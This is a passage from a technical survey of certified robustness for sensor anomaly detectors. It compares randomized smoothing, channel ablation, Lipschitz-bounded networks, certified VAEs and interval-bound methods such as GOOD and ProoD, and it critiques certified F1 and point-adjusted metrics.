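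The certified share would fall in longer windows even if the detector tolerated noise equally well at every length, because slack accumulates over the window. The fall is therefore weak evidence about noise tolerance. With 1,000 noisy copies, a window of 10 steps can have a positive radius if its root-mean-square slack per reading is below about 0.078. At 200 steps, the limit is 0.017. Widening the band from 2 to 10 steps also lowers the share, by 3 percentage points at T = 10 and by 15 at T = 200.

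The F1 scores are more informative because they don't depend on slack. Smoothing raised F1 by 10 points at T = 10 and lowered it by 24 points at T = 200, as one would expect if noise from many readings hides short faults. COUTA's unsmoothed F1 on SMD differed by 10 points between two of the paper's other experiments, so the gain at T = 10 could be chance. The losses at T = 100 and T = 200 are more than twice that difference.

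The mean radius peaks at T = 100, where detection after smoothing is already poor. Fewer windows have a certificate at T = 100 than at T = 50, but those that do have larger radii. The mean includes wrong decisions and comes mostly from normal windows, so the peak is no reason to prefer T = 100.

### An experiment that would isolate the channels

A researcher could measure the effect of the number of channels by training the same detector on nested subsets of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 55 channels from one dataset, such as MSL. Every subset should include the channels that show the labelled faults. The window length and noise level should stay fixed, and the threshold should be set to give the same false-alarm rate each time. Repeating the experiment with different random subsets and training runs would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

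The results should include ℓ2 radii before any conversion to DTW, with separate figures for normal windows and detected faults. Otherwise, slack in the conversion could hide the effect of channel count and window length, or the many normal windows could outweigh the faults in a combined figure.

Real channels partly duplicate each other, so two artificial versions would help explain the result. In one, the researcher adds channels of unrelated normal data to a single faulty channel. In the linear example, going from 1 to 25 channels lowers the fault's radius from 0.78 to 0.25. In the other, the researcher adds copies of the faulty channel, each with its own smoothing noise, and raises σ as far as detection allows, which should increase the radius. Results for real channels would probably fall between the two, and where they fall would show how much the sensors overlap.

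### Attackers who control a few sensors

A realistic attacker may control only a few sensors but be able to report any value from them. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, studied a related attack on DeepVAR, a neural network that forecasts ten series together. The attacker tries to spoil the forecast of one series by changing only a limited number of the other nine, and each change must stay below a set size.

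On electricity data, altering one other series raised the forecast error by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. A second version of the attack, which picks the series at random from a learned distribution, roughly tripled the error when it altered five series. On traffic data, the first version had little effect until it altered five. Forecast-based detectors could be vulnerable in the same way, because they score the gap between forecast and measurement. The attack on GDN by Xaviar and Ardakanian also worked through neighbouring sensors.

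Randomized smoothing was an unreliable defence. With one altered series in the electricity data, smoothing reduced the error under the first attack from 0.341 to 0.283, but under the second it raised the error from 0.436, with no defence, to 0.594.

Liu, Park and colleagues also prove that an attack of ℓ2 size ‖δ‖ changes the smoothed forecast's cumulative probabilities by at most √d · ‖δ‖/σ, where d here is the number of series. This bound weakens as series are added, but the factor √d is unnecessary. Each cumulative probability is an average of values between 0 and 1 under Gaussian noise, so the argument behind the classifier theorem limits its change to 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, which is at most about 0.4‖δ‖/σ for any number of series.

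### Removing channels at random

Gaussian smoothing works poorly against an attacker who can make a sensor report any value, because a large enough change to one sensor exceeds any certified radius. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) randomly removes parts of the input instead of adding noise. The method classifies many copies of an image, each with different pixels missing, and takes the consensus. The certificate gives the number of pixels an attacker can change, by any amount, without changing the classification.

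The same idea works with channels. Suppose a detector scores copies of a window that each keep 5 randomly chosen channels out of 25, and the attacker controls two channels. A copy avoids both with probability

(20/25) × (19/24) ≈ 0.633.

The attack can't affect the score of such a copy, so it can change at most 36.7% of the votes. If more than 86.7% of the copies agree before the attack, the majority decision stays the same. The table gives the required vote share for other cases.

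| Channels kept | 1 channel attacked | 2 attacked | 3 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 58% | 62% |
| 3 | 62% | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 70% | 86.7% | impossible |
| 10 | 90% | impossible | impossible |

With so few channels, the operator may not need random sampling. There are only 2,300 ways to choose 3 channels out of 25, and 53,130 ways to choose 5. Scoring every combination gives the exact vote, so the certificate holds with certainty.

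Keeping fewer channels makes the required majority smaller but gives the detector less information. A detector that receives one channel at a time can't detect that pressure and temperature have stopped moving together. The detector also has to work with missing channels, so an engineer would probably need to train it on random subsets of the channels in normal data.

Alarms for faults that appear in few channels are again the hardest to protect. If the fault appears in one of 25 channels, only 20% of the copies that keep five channels include it. The vote is then "no alarm", and this wrong decision may have a certificate. Even if a copy triggers an alarm whenever it includes a single faulty channel, the fault has to appear in at least eight channels for the alarm to get the 86.7% of votes needed for a certificate against two attacked channels.

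The operator can certify alarms when fewer channels show the fault by requiring fewer votes for an alarm, much like choosing a higher percentile in percentile smoothing. Against one attacked channel, a majority rule certifies the alarm if at least five channels show the fault, while a 25% threshold requires only three. However, with the 25% threshold, a normal window is certified against false alarms only if at most 5% of its copies trigger an alarm, compared with 30% under the majority rule.

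Levine and Feizi's results on images were promising, with a median certificate covering 8 pixels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for a concurrent method based on random noise. In attacks on MNIST, the median classification withstood changes to as many as 31 pixels. But an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels that partly repeat each other, whereas with 25 sensors, one missing channel may be the only one that shows the fault.

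## What other ways are there to certify a detector?

Randomized smoothing uses only a detector's scores on noisy copies of the input. Other certificates instead use the network's weights, either to bound how fast the score can change or to compute the range of scores an attacker can reach. These certificates hold with certainty for a deterministic network, but they rarely give useful radii for networks trained without the certificate in mind.

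### A limit on how fast the score can change

Suppose the anomaly score f changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. An attacker has to move the score all the way to the threshold γ, so no change with an ℓ2 norm below

|f(x) − γ| / L

can flip the decision. The smallest L that works for all inputs is the Lipschitz constant of the score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with such a limit, describes it as the worst-case gain. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the version for classifiers, in which the gap between the two highest class outputs replaces the distance to the threshold.

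For the linear autoencoder from earlier sections, the length of the residual has Lipschitz constant L = 1, because discarding some directions of a change can't make it longer. A threshold of 3 on the squared score corresponds to √3 ≈ 1.73 on the length. The anomaly's residual has length 3, so its certified radius is 3 − 1.73 = 1.27, compared with 0.78 from smoothing at σ = 0.5. For a normal window with no residual, the false-alarm radius is 1.73 instead of 0.63. Both Lipschitz radii are exact, since an attacker can change the residual along its own direction.

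The score here has to be the length of the error, not its square, because a squared error gets steeper as the error grows and so has no Lipschitz constant. Taking the square root of both the score and the threshold solves this without changing any decision.

The radius also stays at 1.27 if the fault appears in only one of 25 channels, compared with 0.25 under smoothing, because the healthy channels contribute nothing to the score without added noise. In practice, normal windows leave small residuals in every channel, so the operator would have to raise the threshold somewhat as channels are added.

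Smoothing itself produces a Lipschitz bound. If a is the share of noisy copies that score above the threshold, the classifier theorem implies that σΦ⁻¹(a) changes by at most 1 per unit of input change. This holds for any network, however steeply its score changes, but smoothing makes the score noisy and requires many evaluations.

If L is known, the operator can also choose a threshold for a given attack budget. An anomaly that scores above γ still scores above γ − Ls after any change of size s. Lowering the threshold by Ls therefore catches every anomaly the detector would have caught without an attack, but it also causes more false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses similar reasoning to detect manipulated inputs to an existing classifier. A small change that flips the classifier's decision can't move the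 input far past the decision boundary, so inputs very close to the boundary are suspicious.

### Why ordinary autoencoders get tiny radii

The usual way to bound L for a deep network is layer by layer. Each weight matrix stretches a change in its input by at most a factor of its spectral norm, and common activation functions such as ReLU don't stretch it further. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L.

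Suppose an autoencoder has six layers that each enlarge a change by at most a factor of 2. A change to the input then moves the reproduction by at most 2⁶ = 64 times as much. The residual is the input minus the reproduction, so it moves by at most 1 + 64 = 65 times the change, and the radius in the example falls from 1.27 to about 0.02.

The true radius may be much larger, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. The bound also assumes that the input and its reproduction move in opposite directions, but a good autoencoder's reproduction of normal data moves with the input. Even for the linear autoencoder, adding 1 for the input and 1 for the reproduction gives L = 2 instead of the correct 1, which halves the certified radius.

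Ordinary networks can also be very steep. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained conventional networks to separate two-dimensional toy data from the surrounding space. The steepest slope at any training point ranged from 27 to 1,421 across five datasets. The radii were not necessarily tiny, since the outputs also grew beyond 1,000. These slopes can't provide a certificate, because the network may be steeper between training points.

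Errors in the certifying program can also invalidate a guarantee. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an earlier Lipschitz certifier for classifiers certified any output with all elements equal as robust at every radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output, as Tobler et al. did for three image datasets. Their replacement is a formally verified program. It computes the Lipschitz bounds once and reuses them for each input, so certification adds little computation.

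### One-class detectors with a built-in limit

An engineer can avoid the loose bound by building a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Béthune and colleagues use weight matrices that preserve length, as rotations do, and an activation function that only sorts values within small groups.

This network is trained to estimate the distance from an input to the boundary of the region that contains normal data, positive inside and negative outside. Reversing the sign gives an anomaly score. Training needs no real anomalies. It starts from random points, moves them towards the network's current boundary, trains the network to separate them from normal data, and repeats.

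Because an attack of size ε can move each score by at most ε, a lower bound on the AUC is easy to compute. The attacker can shift a normal input's score toward anomalous by up to ε and an anomaly's score toward normal by up to ε, so a correctly ordered pair stays in order if its scores differ by more than 2ε. The published formula has the wrong sign in front of 2ε, which would make the AUC bound rise as ε grows, but the reported values fall as they should. This certificate covers evasion and false alarms together.

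Béthune and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They trained on one class at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified AUC, MNIST | Certified AUC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.03 | 93.2 | 53.1 |
| 0.06 | 89.9 | 48.8 |
| 0.14 | 78.4 | 38.4 |
| 0.28 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

The radii apply to the whole image, so on MNIST, a radius of 0.14 covers a change to each pixel of only about 0.5% of the brightness range if the attacker changes every pixel equally. Results also vary greatly between digits. At the largest radius, the certified AUC was 96.2 for the digit 1 and 14.1 for the digit 2.

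On clean MNIST images, the detector performed about as well as Deep SVDD, a one-class detector without certificates, which had an AUC of 94.8. Both detectors performed poorly on CIFAR-10, where Deep SVDD had an AUC of 64.8. When the task was to learn cats and flag dogs, the AUC barely exceeded 55. Béthune and colleagues suspect that ℓ2 distance between pixels is a poor measure of how unusual a photograph is.

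The method did better on tabular data. Across 19 datasets with 3 to 400 variables, its average rank was 7.1 among 15 methods, and the best method averaged 4.5. A time-series window is also a list of numbers, so the same network could score it, but the experiments didn't include any time series.

*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) uses a Lipschitz limit for another purpose, to stop the detector from reproducing outliers too well. The detector learns intervals that contain normal values. When an input falls outside all of them, the limit on the decoder keeps the reproduction close to one fixed output. The resulting inequality held for every such test point, but the limit lowered the average AUC from 90.8 to 85.1. The method doesn't give an attack radius, which would also require a limit on how much an attack can change the code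 passed to the decoder.

### Certifying a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the compressed code. The model uses them to draw a random code, which it then decodes. The same input can therefore give different reproductions, so a certificate has to include a probability.

An early attempt, *Provably robust deep generative models* (Condessa and Kolter, 2020), trained a VAE with a guaranteed lower bound related to the likelihood of an input under attack. Such a bound helps against false alarms in a detector that flags low-likelihood inputs, but preventing evasion would require an upper bound.

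Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, instead limit how far the reproduction can move. Let L_E and L_D be the Lipschitz constants of the encoder's mean and the decoder, and let s be the length of the vector of standard deviations, which the engineer fixes in advance. With probability at least q, the reproductions before and after the attack differ by no more than t, as long as the ℓ2 size of the attack is below

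√((1 − q)(t/L_D)² − 4s²) / L_E.

The formula applies to every input, and the engineer can choose all the quantities in it before training. With L_E = L_D = 1, s = 0.1, t = 1 and q = 0.9, it gives 0.24. The paper also derives a second bound, which is better in this case and gives 0.38 if the code contains five numbers.

In tests on MNIST, the Lipschitz constants affected robustness much more than the standard deviations did. In one example, the constrained VAE's reconstructions were robust to an attack with ℓ2 norm up to 3, unlike those of a standard VAE.

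This certificate applies to the reproduction, not to an anomaly score. But by the triangle inequality, the reconstruction error changes by at most the size of the attack plus the distance the reproduction moves. Suppose an anomaly has a reconstruction error of at least 3 whichever code the model draws, and the threshold is again 1.73. With the constants above and the second bound, the detector still raises the alarm with at least 90% probability after any change of ℓ2 size up to about 0.33. That probability applies to each random draw, so an attacker who can try repeatedly may eventually succeed.

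Making the constants smaller would increase the radius, but the product of L_E and L_D can't be much below 1. The encoder and decoder together have to preserve the differences between normal windows to reproduce those windows accurately.

### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each input can take under attack and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. It suits the ℓ∞ norm, which limits each input separately.

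Suppose a tiny detector takes two readings, 1.0 and 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The first reading then lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron computes the first reading minus the second, and the second neuron computes their sum. Both use ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and has no effect here. The score is the sum of the two neurons' outputs.

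| Quantity | Value without attack | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| Second neuron | 1.5 | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7 |
| Score | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The method certifies the alarm if the threshold is 1.5 but not if it is 1.7, although no attack of this size can silence the alarm at either threshold. The two neurons can't reach their minimums at the same time, because the first neuron does so only when the second reading is 0.6, and the second neuron only when that reading is 0.4. The score is always twice the first reading, so it never falls below 1.8. Interval arithmetic ignores such dependencies between neurons, and the resulting error can grow with every layer.

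Engineers deal with this by training the network to keep the computed ranges narrow. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) does this for VAEs without limiting the Lipschitz constants or fixing the standard deviations. Its method, CIVET, computes ranges for the encoder's means and standard deviations, then finds a box that contains the random code with a chosen probability for every possible attack. Passing the box through the decoder gives an upper limit on the error, which the training then reduces. The paper reports strong guarantees on images and wireless data, with a small loss of ordinary performance. If the error is the anomaly score, the upper limit rules out false alarms. The same box would also give a lower limit, which could certify an alarm.

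### GOOD: a limit on false confidence

Most certified detectors based on intervals come from out-of-distribution detection, a related task in which a classifier should detect when an input belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. A common method treats low confidence as a sign of an outlier, where confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely class. An evasion attack then tries to raise the confidence on an outlier.

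*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses intervals to compute an upper limit on the confidence an attacker can reach around an outlier. Its method, GOOD, trains the classifier to keep this limit low, using labelled images of the known classes and 50 million other images as outliers.

Some of those outliers look like the known classes, and keeping their confidence low also lowers the confidence on normal images. The engineer can therefore apply the worst-case limit to only the easiest outliers, such as the easiest 80%. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with test outliers from the related collection CIFAR-100. The attacker can change each pixel of an outlier by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Outlier exposure trains on similar data without the worst-case limit.

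| Training | Accuracy on known classes | Clean AUC | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| GOOD, limit on 80% of outliers | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, limit on all outliers | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The strongest guarantee is only slightly better than chance, and the clean AUC is 22 points lower than with outlier exposure. GOOD does much better when the outliers look very different from the known classes. For a classifier of house numbers with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, the clean AUC was 99.7, and the guaranteed AUC was 98.1 even with changes of 0.03 per pixel.

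On handwritten digits with letters as outliers, GOOD reached a clean AUC of 99.0 without having seen letters in training. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the guaranteed AUC was only 3.3, while the best attack tried lowered the AUC to 53.8. Either the intervals were very loose or a better attack exists.

### ProoD: a separate certified discriminator

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) avoids most of the loss in clean detection by using two networks. A small discriminator, trained with interval bounds, estimates the probability π that an image belongs to the known distribution. A large ordinary classifier assigns class probabilities. The combined system, ProoD, multiplies these probabilities by π and spreads the remaining 1 − π equally over the K classes.

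If π stays below some limit for every permitted attack, the confidence can't exceed that limit times (K − 1)/K, plus 1/K. With ten classes and a limit of 0.3, the confidence is at most 0.37, whatever the large classifier outputs. Only the small discriminator needs a certificate, so the classifier can have any architecture.

ProoD also trains on outliers, which come from a general image collection in the CIFAR experiments. The table shows its results for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel.

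| Detector | Accuracy on known classes | Clean AUC | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| GOOD, limit on 80% of outliers | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | not a classifier | 72.6 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

ProoD loses no accuracy or clean detection performance here, and its guaranteed AUC is within a point of the AUC under attack, so more precise bounds would hardly improve the guarantee. On larger photographs of animals, with flowers, aircraft or cars as outliers, the guaranteed AUC was between 57.5 and 67.4 and the clean AUC between 96.9 and 99.9. With CIFAR-100 as the known distribution and house numbers as outliers, the guaranteed AUC was only 19.7.

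An anomaly detector usually has no class labels for its normal data, so it couldn't use ProoD's large classifier in this form. The discriminator works without class labels, but its clean AUC was 25.7 points below the full system's. It also needs outliers for training, and water plant sensor data has no obvious equivalent to a collection of random photographs.

A detector can also have an acceptable AUC but lack protection at the threshold an operator would use. Meinke and colleagues report that when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, neither ProoD nor any other current method gives a useful bound on the share of outliers that pass as normal under attack.

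### The attack that GOOD and ProoD leave open

Both methods certify only outliers, so they don't rule out false-alarm attacks. Meinke and colleagues deliberately exclude these attacks, arguing that a slightly altered normal image may be unusual enough that the detector should flag it, and that robustness on normal images reduces accuracy. Excluding them makes sense for a classifier that can ask a person for help, but less sense for a control-room alarm.

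*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tests detectors against attacks on normal images, on outliers and on both. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, about three times ProoD's limit, almost all the earlier detectors tested did worse than chance. In a two-dimensional example, training against attacks on outliers tightened the boundary around normal data, which can make false alarms easier to trigger. Interval bounds can certify against both false alarms and missed outliers, but the engineer would have to train for both and might lose more detection performance on unattacked data.

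### Smoothing and intervals in one detector

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) adds a diffusion denoiser to ProoD. The resulting system, DISTRO, denoises the image in one step before passing it to the main classifier, and keeps ProoD's discriminator. Propagating intervals through the discriminator gives the ℓ∞ guarantee, and smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies gives an ℓ2 bound on the confidence.

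The table shows averages over several sets of outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the known distribution. ATOM is a detector trained against attacks on outliers.

| Detector | Clean AUC | AUC under ℓ∞ attack | Guaranteed ℓ∞ AUC | Reported ℓ2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.8 | 37.9 | 0 | 46.9 |
| ATOM | 98.8 | 44.7 | 0 | 97.2 |
| ProoD | 98.7 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 52.4 |
| DISTRO | 98.7 | 83.2 | 59.5 | 89.0 |

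The denoiser barely changes the ℓ∞ guarantee, because that guarantee comes from the discriminator. The 19-point gain under attack is empirical, and it shrank to 7 points when Franco and colleagues retrained all the detectors with the same architecture and outlier data.

Their ℓ2 figures are not guaranteed worst-case values. If the smoothed confidence p is at most one half, their theorem gives no bound and they assign the image a score of 0, so an outlier with no certificate gets the best possible score. They also use upper bounds for both normal images and outliers, whereas a worst-case comparison would not raise the scores of normal images. ATOM, for example, has the highest ℓ2 AUC in the table but a certified classification accuracy of 0% under the same noise.

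The bound is also loose. For all changes smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), it limits the confidence to p + √(2/π)Φ⁻¹(p). This limit is 0.80 at p = 0.6, and above p ≈ 0.66 it exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the confidence. The standard bound for the mean of a score between 0 and 1 gives 0.69 at p = 0.6 and never reaches 1. A valid ℓ2 comparison would use the standard bound at one fixed radius for every outlier, including those with p below one half.

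### Which method suits a time-series detector?

| Method | Norm | What the certificate covers | Special training | Outlier data | Time-series tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing | ℓ2 | Evasion and false alarms | Optional | No | Yes |
| One-class network of Béthune and colleagues | ℓ2 | Evasion and false alarms | Yes | Generated | No |
| VAE of Barrett and colleagues | ℓ2 | Movement of the reproduction | Yes | No | No |
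| CIVET | Usually ℓ∞ | Upper limit on the VAE's error | Yes | No | Wireless data |
| GOOD | ℓ∞ | Evasion | Yes | Yes | No |
| ProoD | ℓ∞ | Evasion | Yes | Yes | No |
| DISTRO | ℓ∞ by intervals, ℓ2 by smoothing | Evasion in ℓ∞; ℓ2 AUC not worst-case | Yes, for the discriminator | Yes | No |

Smoothing is the practical choice for an operator who wants to keep an existing detector. If retraining is possible, the one-class network looks like the best alternative for sensor data, because it covers both kinds of attack and needs neither real outliers nor noisy copies. Its results on photographs are weak, so it is probably best to start with short windows and few channels.

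Lipschitz bounds also apply to forecast-based detectors. If the score is the gap between a new reading and its forecast, and the forecaster has a Lipschitz constant L_F, the score's constant is at most √(1 + L_F²), because the attacker has to divide the budget between the new reading and the earlier ones. GDN divides each sensor's error by the interquartile range of that sensor's errors, so a range of 0.1 multiplies the constant by 10. A sensor whose forecasts are usually very accurate has a small interquartile range, which can make the certified radius of the whole detector small.

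None of these methods solves the problem with shifts in time. A Lipschitz radius has no sampling ceiling, but the DTW conversion can still reduce it to zero. If a window contains a single spike of height h and the linear autoencoder reproduces the rest perfectly, the residual is at most h, so the autoencoder's radius is below h. With a band of four steps, the slack is 3h, which is larger than that radius, so the DTW radius is zero.

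## How should certified detection be measured, and what does it leave out?

A certified radius applies to a single window, so papers summarize the radii across a test set with a few metrics. On some of the usual metrics, a detector can score well for being stable even when it is wrong. These metrics also score each window separately, although an attacker targets a continuous recording.

### Four measures on ten windows

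Suppose a detector has processed these ten windows, four of which contain a fault.

| Window | Truth | Decision | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault | Alarm | 0.8 |
| 2 | Fault | Alarm | 0.4 |
| 3 | Fault | Alarm | 0.1 |
| 4 | Fault | No alarm | 0.9 |
| 5 | Normal | No alarm | 1.1 |
| 6 | Normal | No alarm | 0.9 |
| 7 | Normal | No alarm | 0.7 |
| 8 | Normal | No alarm | 0.4 |
| 9 | Normal | No alarm | 0 |
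| 10 | Normal | Alarm | 0.2 |

The certified proportion, the share of windows with a radius above zero, is 90% here. That 90% includes windows 4 and 10, where the detector is wrong.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of windows that the detector classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. At a radius of 0.3, windows 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 qualify, so certified accuracy is 60%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 80%.

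Certified F1 is the F1 score in the worst case that the certificates allow. Without an attack, the detector catches three faults, misses one and raises one false alarm, so F1 is 6/(6 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. Liu and colleagues compute certified F1 separately for each direction of attack. For evasion, they count every fault without a certified alarm as missed. At a radius of 0.3, window 3 counts as missed along with window 4, and certified F1 is 4/(4 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.57. For false-alarm attacks, they count every normal window without a certificate as a false alarm. Window 9 then counts as a false alarm along with window 10, and certified F1 is 6/(6 + 2 + 1) ≈ 0.67.

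An attacker who suppresses the alarm in window 3 and also triggers one in window 9 reduces F1 to 4/(4 + 2 + 2) = 0.50, which is below both figures. So neither published curve gives a lower bound on F1 when an attacker combines the two attacks. Computing the combined figure requires no new noisy copies, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Certified AUC doesn't use a threshold. It is the share of pairs, one anomaly and one normal window each, in which the anomaly's lowest possible score under attack is still above the normal window's highest. The percentile lemma supplies both limits. (The figures that Cao and colleagues report for AdvRAD depend instead on whether each decision has a certificate.)

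### Stable and useless

Smoothed COUTA certified 99.86% of the credit-card inputs, but its F1 score on them was only 0.003, down from 0.192 before smoothing. Only 0.17% of these inputs are anomalies, so a detector that flagged every input would catch all the anomalies with a precision of 0.0017, and its F1 would also be 0.003. Smoothed COUTA may be flagging nearly every input, in which case nearly all its certificates are for false alarms.

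Certified accuracy has the opposite weakness. A detector that never raises an alarm has a certified accuracy of 99.83% on the same data at any radius, even though it misses every anomaly. *Position* gives a similar example of a classifier that picks the same class with probability 0.75 regardless of the input. Every input gets a worthless certificate with a radius of 0.67σ.

When anomalies are rare, it is more informative to report both the share of anomalies with a certified alarm and the share of normal windows with a certified "no alarm" at each radius. In the ten-window example, these shares are 2 of 4 and 4 of 6 at a radius of 0.3.

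### One hit can count as a hundred

Liu and colleagues compute their F1 scores with point adjustment, which counts every step of an anomalous stretch as correctly detected if the detector raises an alarm at any one of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the rationale that an operator who gets one alarm can look at the surrounding data and find the rest of the anomaly.

However, long stretches are easy to hit by accident. Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, including ten anomalous stretches of 100 steps each, and a detector raises an alarm at a random 2% of steps. It hits any given stretch with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. After adjustment, it gets credit for about 867 of the 1,000 anomalous steps and has about 180 false alarms, so its F1 is about 0.85. Without adjustment, its F1 is about 0.03.

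Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random anomaly scores can reach a near-perfect F1 under point adjustment, according to Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026). *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that random guessing beats state-of-the-art models under some configurations. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) shows that a single long anomaly can keep precision as high as 0.8 despite two false alarms.

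The test data may be a problem too. Wu and Keogh (2021), the source of the two UCR datasets that Liu and colleagues use, argue that current benchmarks are flawed and create an illusion of progress.

### What this does to certified F1

Certificates make the problem worse, because a detector that ignores its input is perfectly robust. For example, if a timer raises an alarm every 100 steps, no change to the sensor readings can affect its decisions, so they are all certified at every radius. In the recording above, the timer raises one alarm in every anomalous stretch and 90 false alarms. Its certified scores are the same as its ordinary scores, and they depend heavily on the scoring rule.

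| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 92% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Adjustment for recall only | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Adjustment only if the detector flags 10% of the stretch | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |

*Navigating the Metric Maze* discusses both alternatives in the last two rows. Calculating precision before the adjustment still treats one alarm as enough, but prevents a lucky hit from hiding the false alarms.

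Liu and colleagues define certified F1 by counting individual windows, but they don't say whether they adjust it. If they do, it can be as inflated as the timer's score. Otherwise, it isn't comparable with their ordinary F1, and part of the fall on SMAP from 0.961 to about 0.5 at a radius of 0.2 would come from the change of scoring rule.

Another correction is to subtract the score a detector would get by chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for a different family of scores, which give partial credit for alarms near an anomaly. It divides the gain over a random detector by the largest possible gain. If the timer replaced the random detector as the baseline, a certified F1 of 0.97 in the example would become (0.97 − 0.957)/(1 − 0.957) ≈ 0.30.

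Lyu tested the newer metrics on six benchmarks by giving them random scores. In a single run, a random detector seldom came within 10% of the best real one. But some metrics failed quickly if a researcher could report the best of several random attempts. Under Affiliation-F1, which rewards alarms close in time to an anomaly, random scores were competitive on a quarter of the series after three attempts. Under metrics based on the ROC curve, from which AUC is calculated, this took about 9 to 11 attempts. Metrics based on precision and recall remained reliable, as did the rule that requires a minimum share of the stretch, with one benchmark as an exception. Certified detection gives researchers many such attempts, because they can vary the noise level, percentile, window length and band before choosing what to report.

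### From one window to a recording

When a 50-step window moves forward one step at a time, each reading appears in 50 windows. Suppose a fault sets off the alarm in 50 consecutive windows, each with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.2. All 50 windows share one reading, so an attacker might silence every alarm with a single change of 0.2 to that reading.

If the attacker's total change to the recording is smaller than the largest radius among these windows, at least the alarm in the window with that radius survives, so the fault is still detected. This is a sounder reason to credit one alarm per stretch, as long as that alarm is certified.

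A collective certificate limits how many decisions an attacker can flip at once. Suppose ten windows that don't overlap each have an alarm with a radius of 0.3, and the attacker has a total ℓ2 budget of 0.5. No single alarm is guaranteed to survive. But silencing k of them takes a total change of at least 0.3√k, which exceeds 0.5 when k = 3, so at least eight alarms survive, although nobody can say which. If the windows overlap, the gain is much smaller, because changing two readings by 0.3 each could affect 100 windows.

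*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) develops such certificates for models that produce many outputs from one large input. It generalizes an earlier version by Schuchardt and colleagues (2021), which relies on each output depending on only part of the input. A sliding-window detector meets this condition by design, so adapting the method looks feasible.

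Kumar, Sadasiyan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, take a different approach and certify the average performance over a whole stream. The model scores one noisy copy of each window instead of a thousand. The attacker may change items in the stream by an average of ε and can save up this budget for an important moment. If each prediction uses the last w items, average performance falls by at most

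w · (2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1),

however long the stream is. The expression in brackets is the most that a change of size ε to one item can alter the expected result for one window, and the factor w appears because each item is in up to w windows.

For 50-step windows that move one step at a time, with σ = 0.5, keeping the loss below 10 percentage points requires an average change below 0.0025 per step. The factor of 50 can hardly be reduced. An attacker who puts all of the allowed change into one reading in every 50 affects every window by that full amount, and against the worst possible model the resulting loss comes very close to the bound.

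A guarantee about the average is also weak when faults are rare. Only about 4% of the time steps in SMD are anomalous, so a loss of 10 percentage points could include every one of them. Kumar and colleagues used w = 2 in their attack experiments on spoken keywords and human movement, with long chunks of signal as items. A detector operator could also get w = 2 by moving the window half its length each time. The average change per half-window could then be about 0.06 with the same guaranteed limit on the loss, but alarms would come later.

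### False certificates add up

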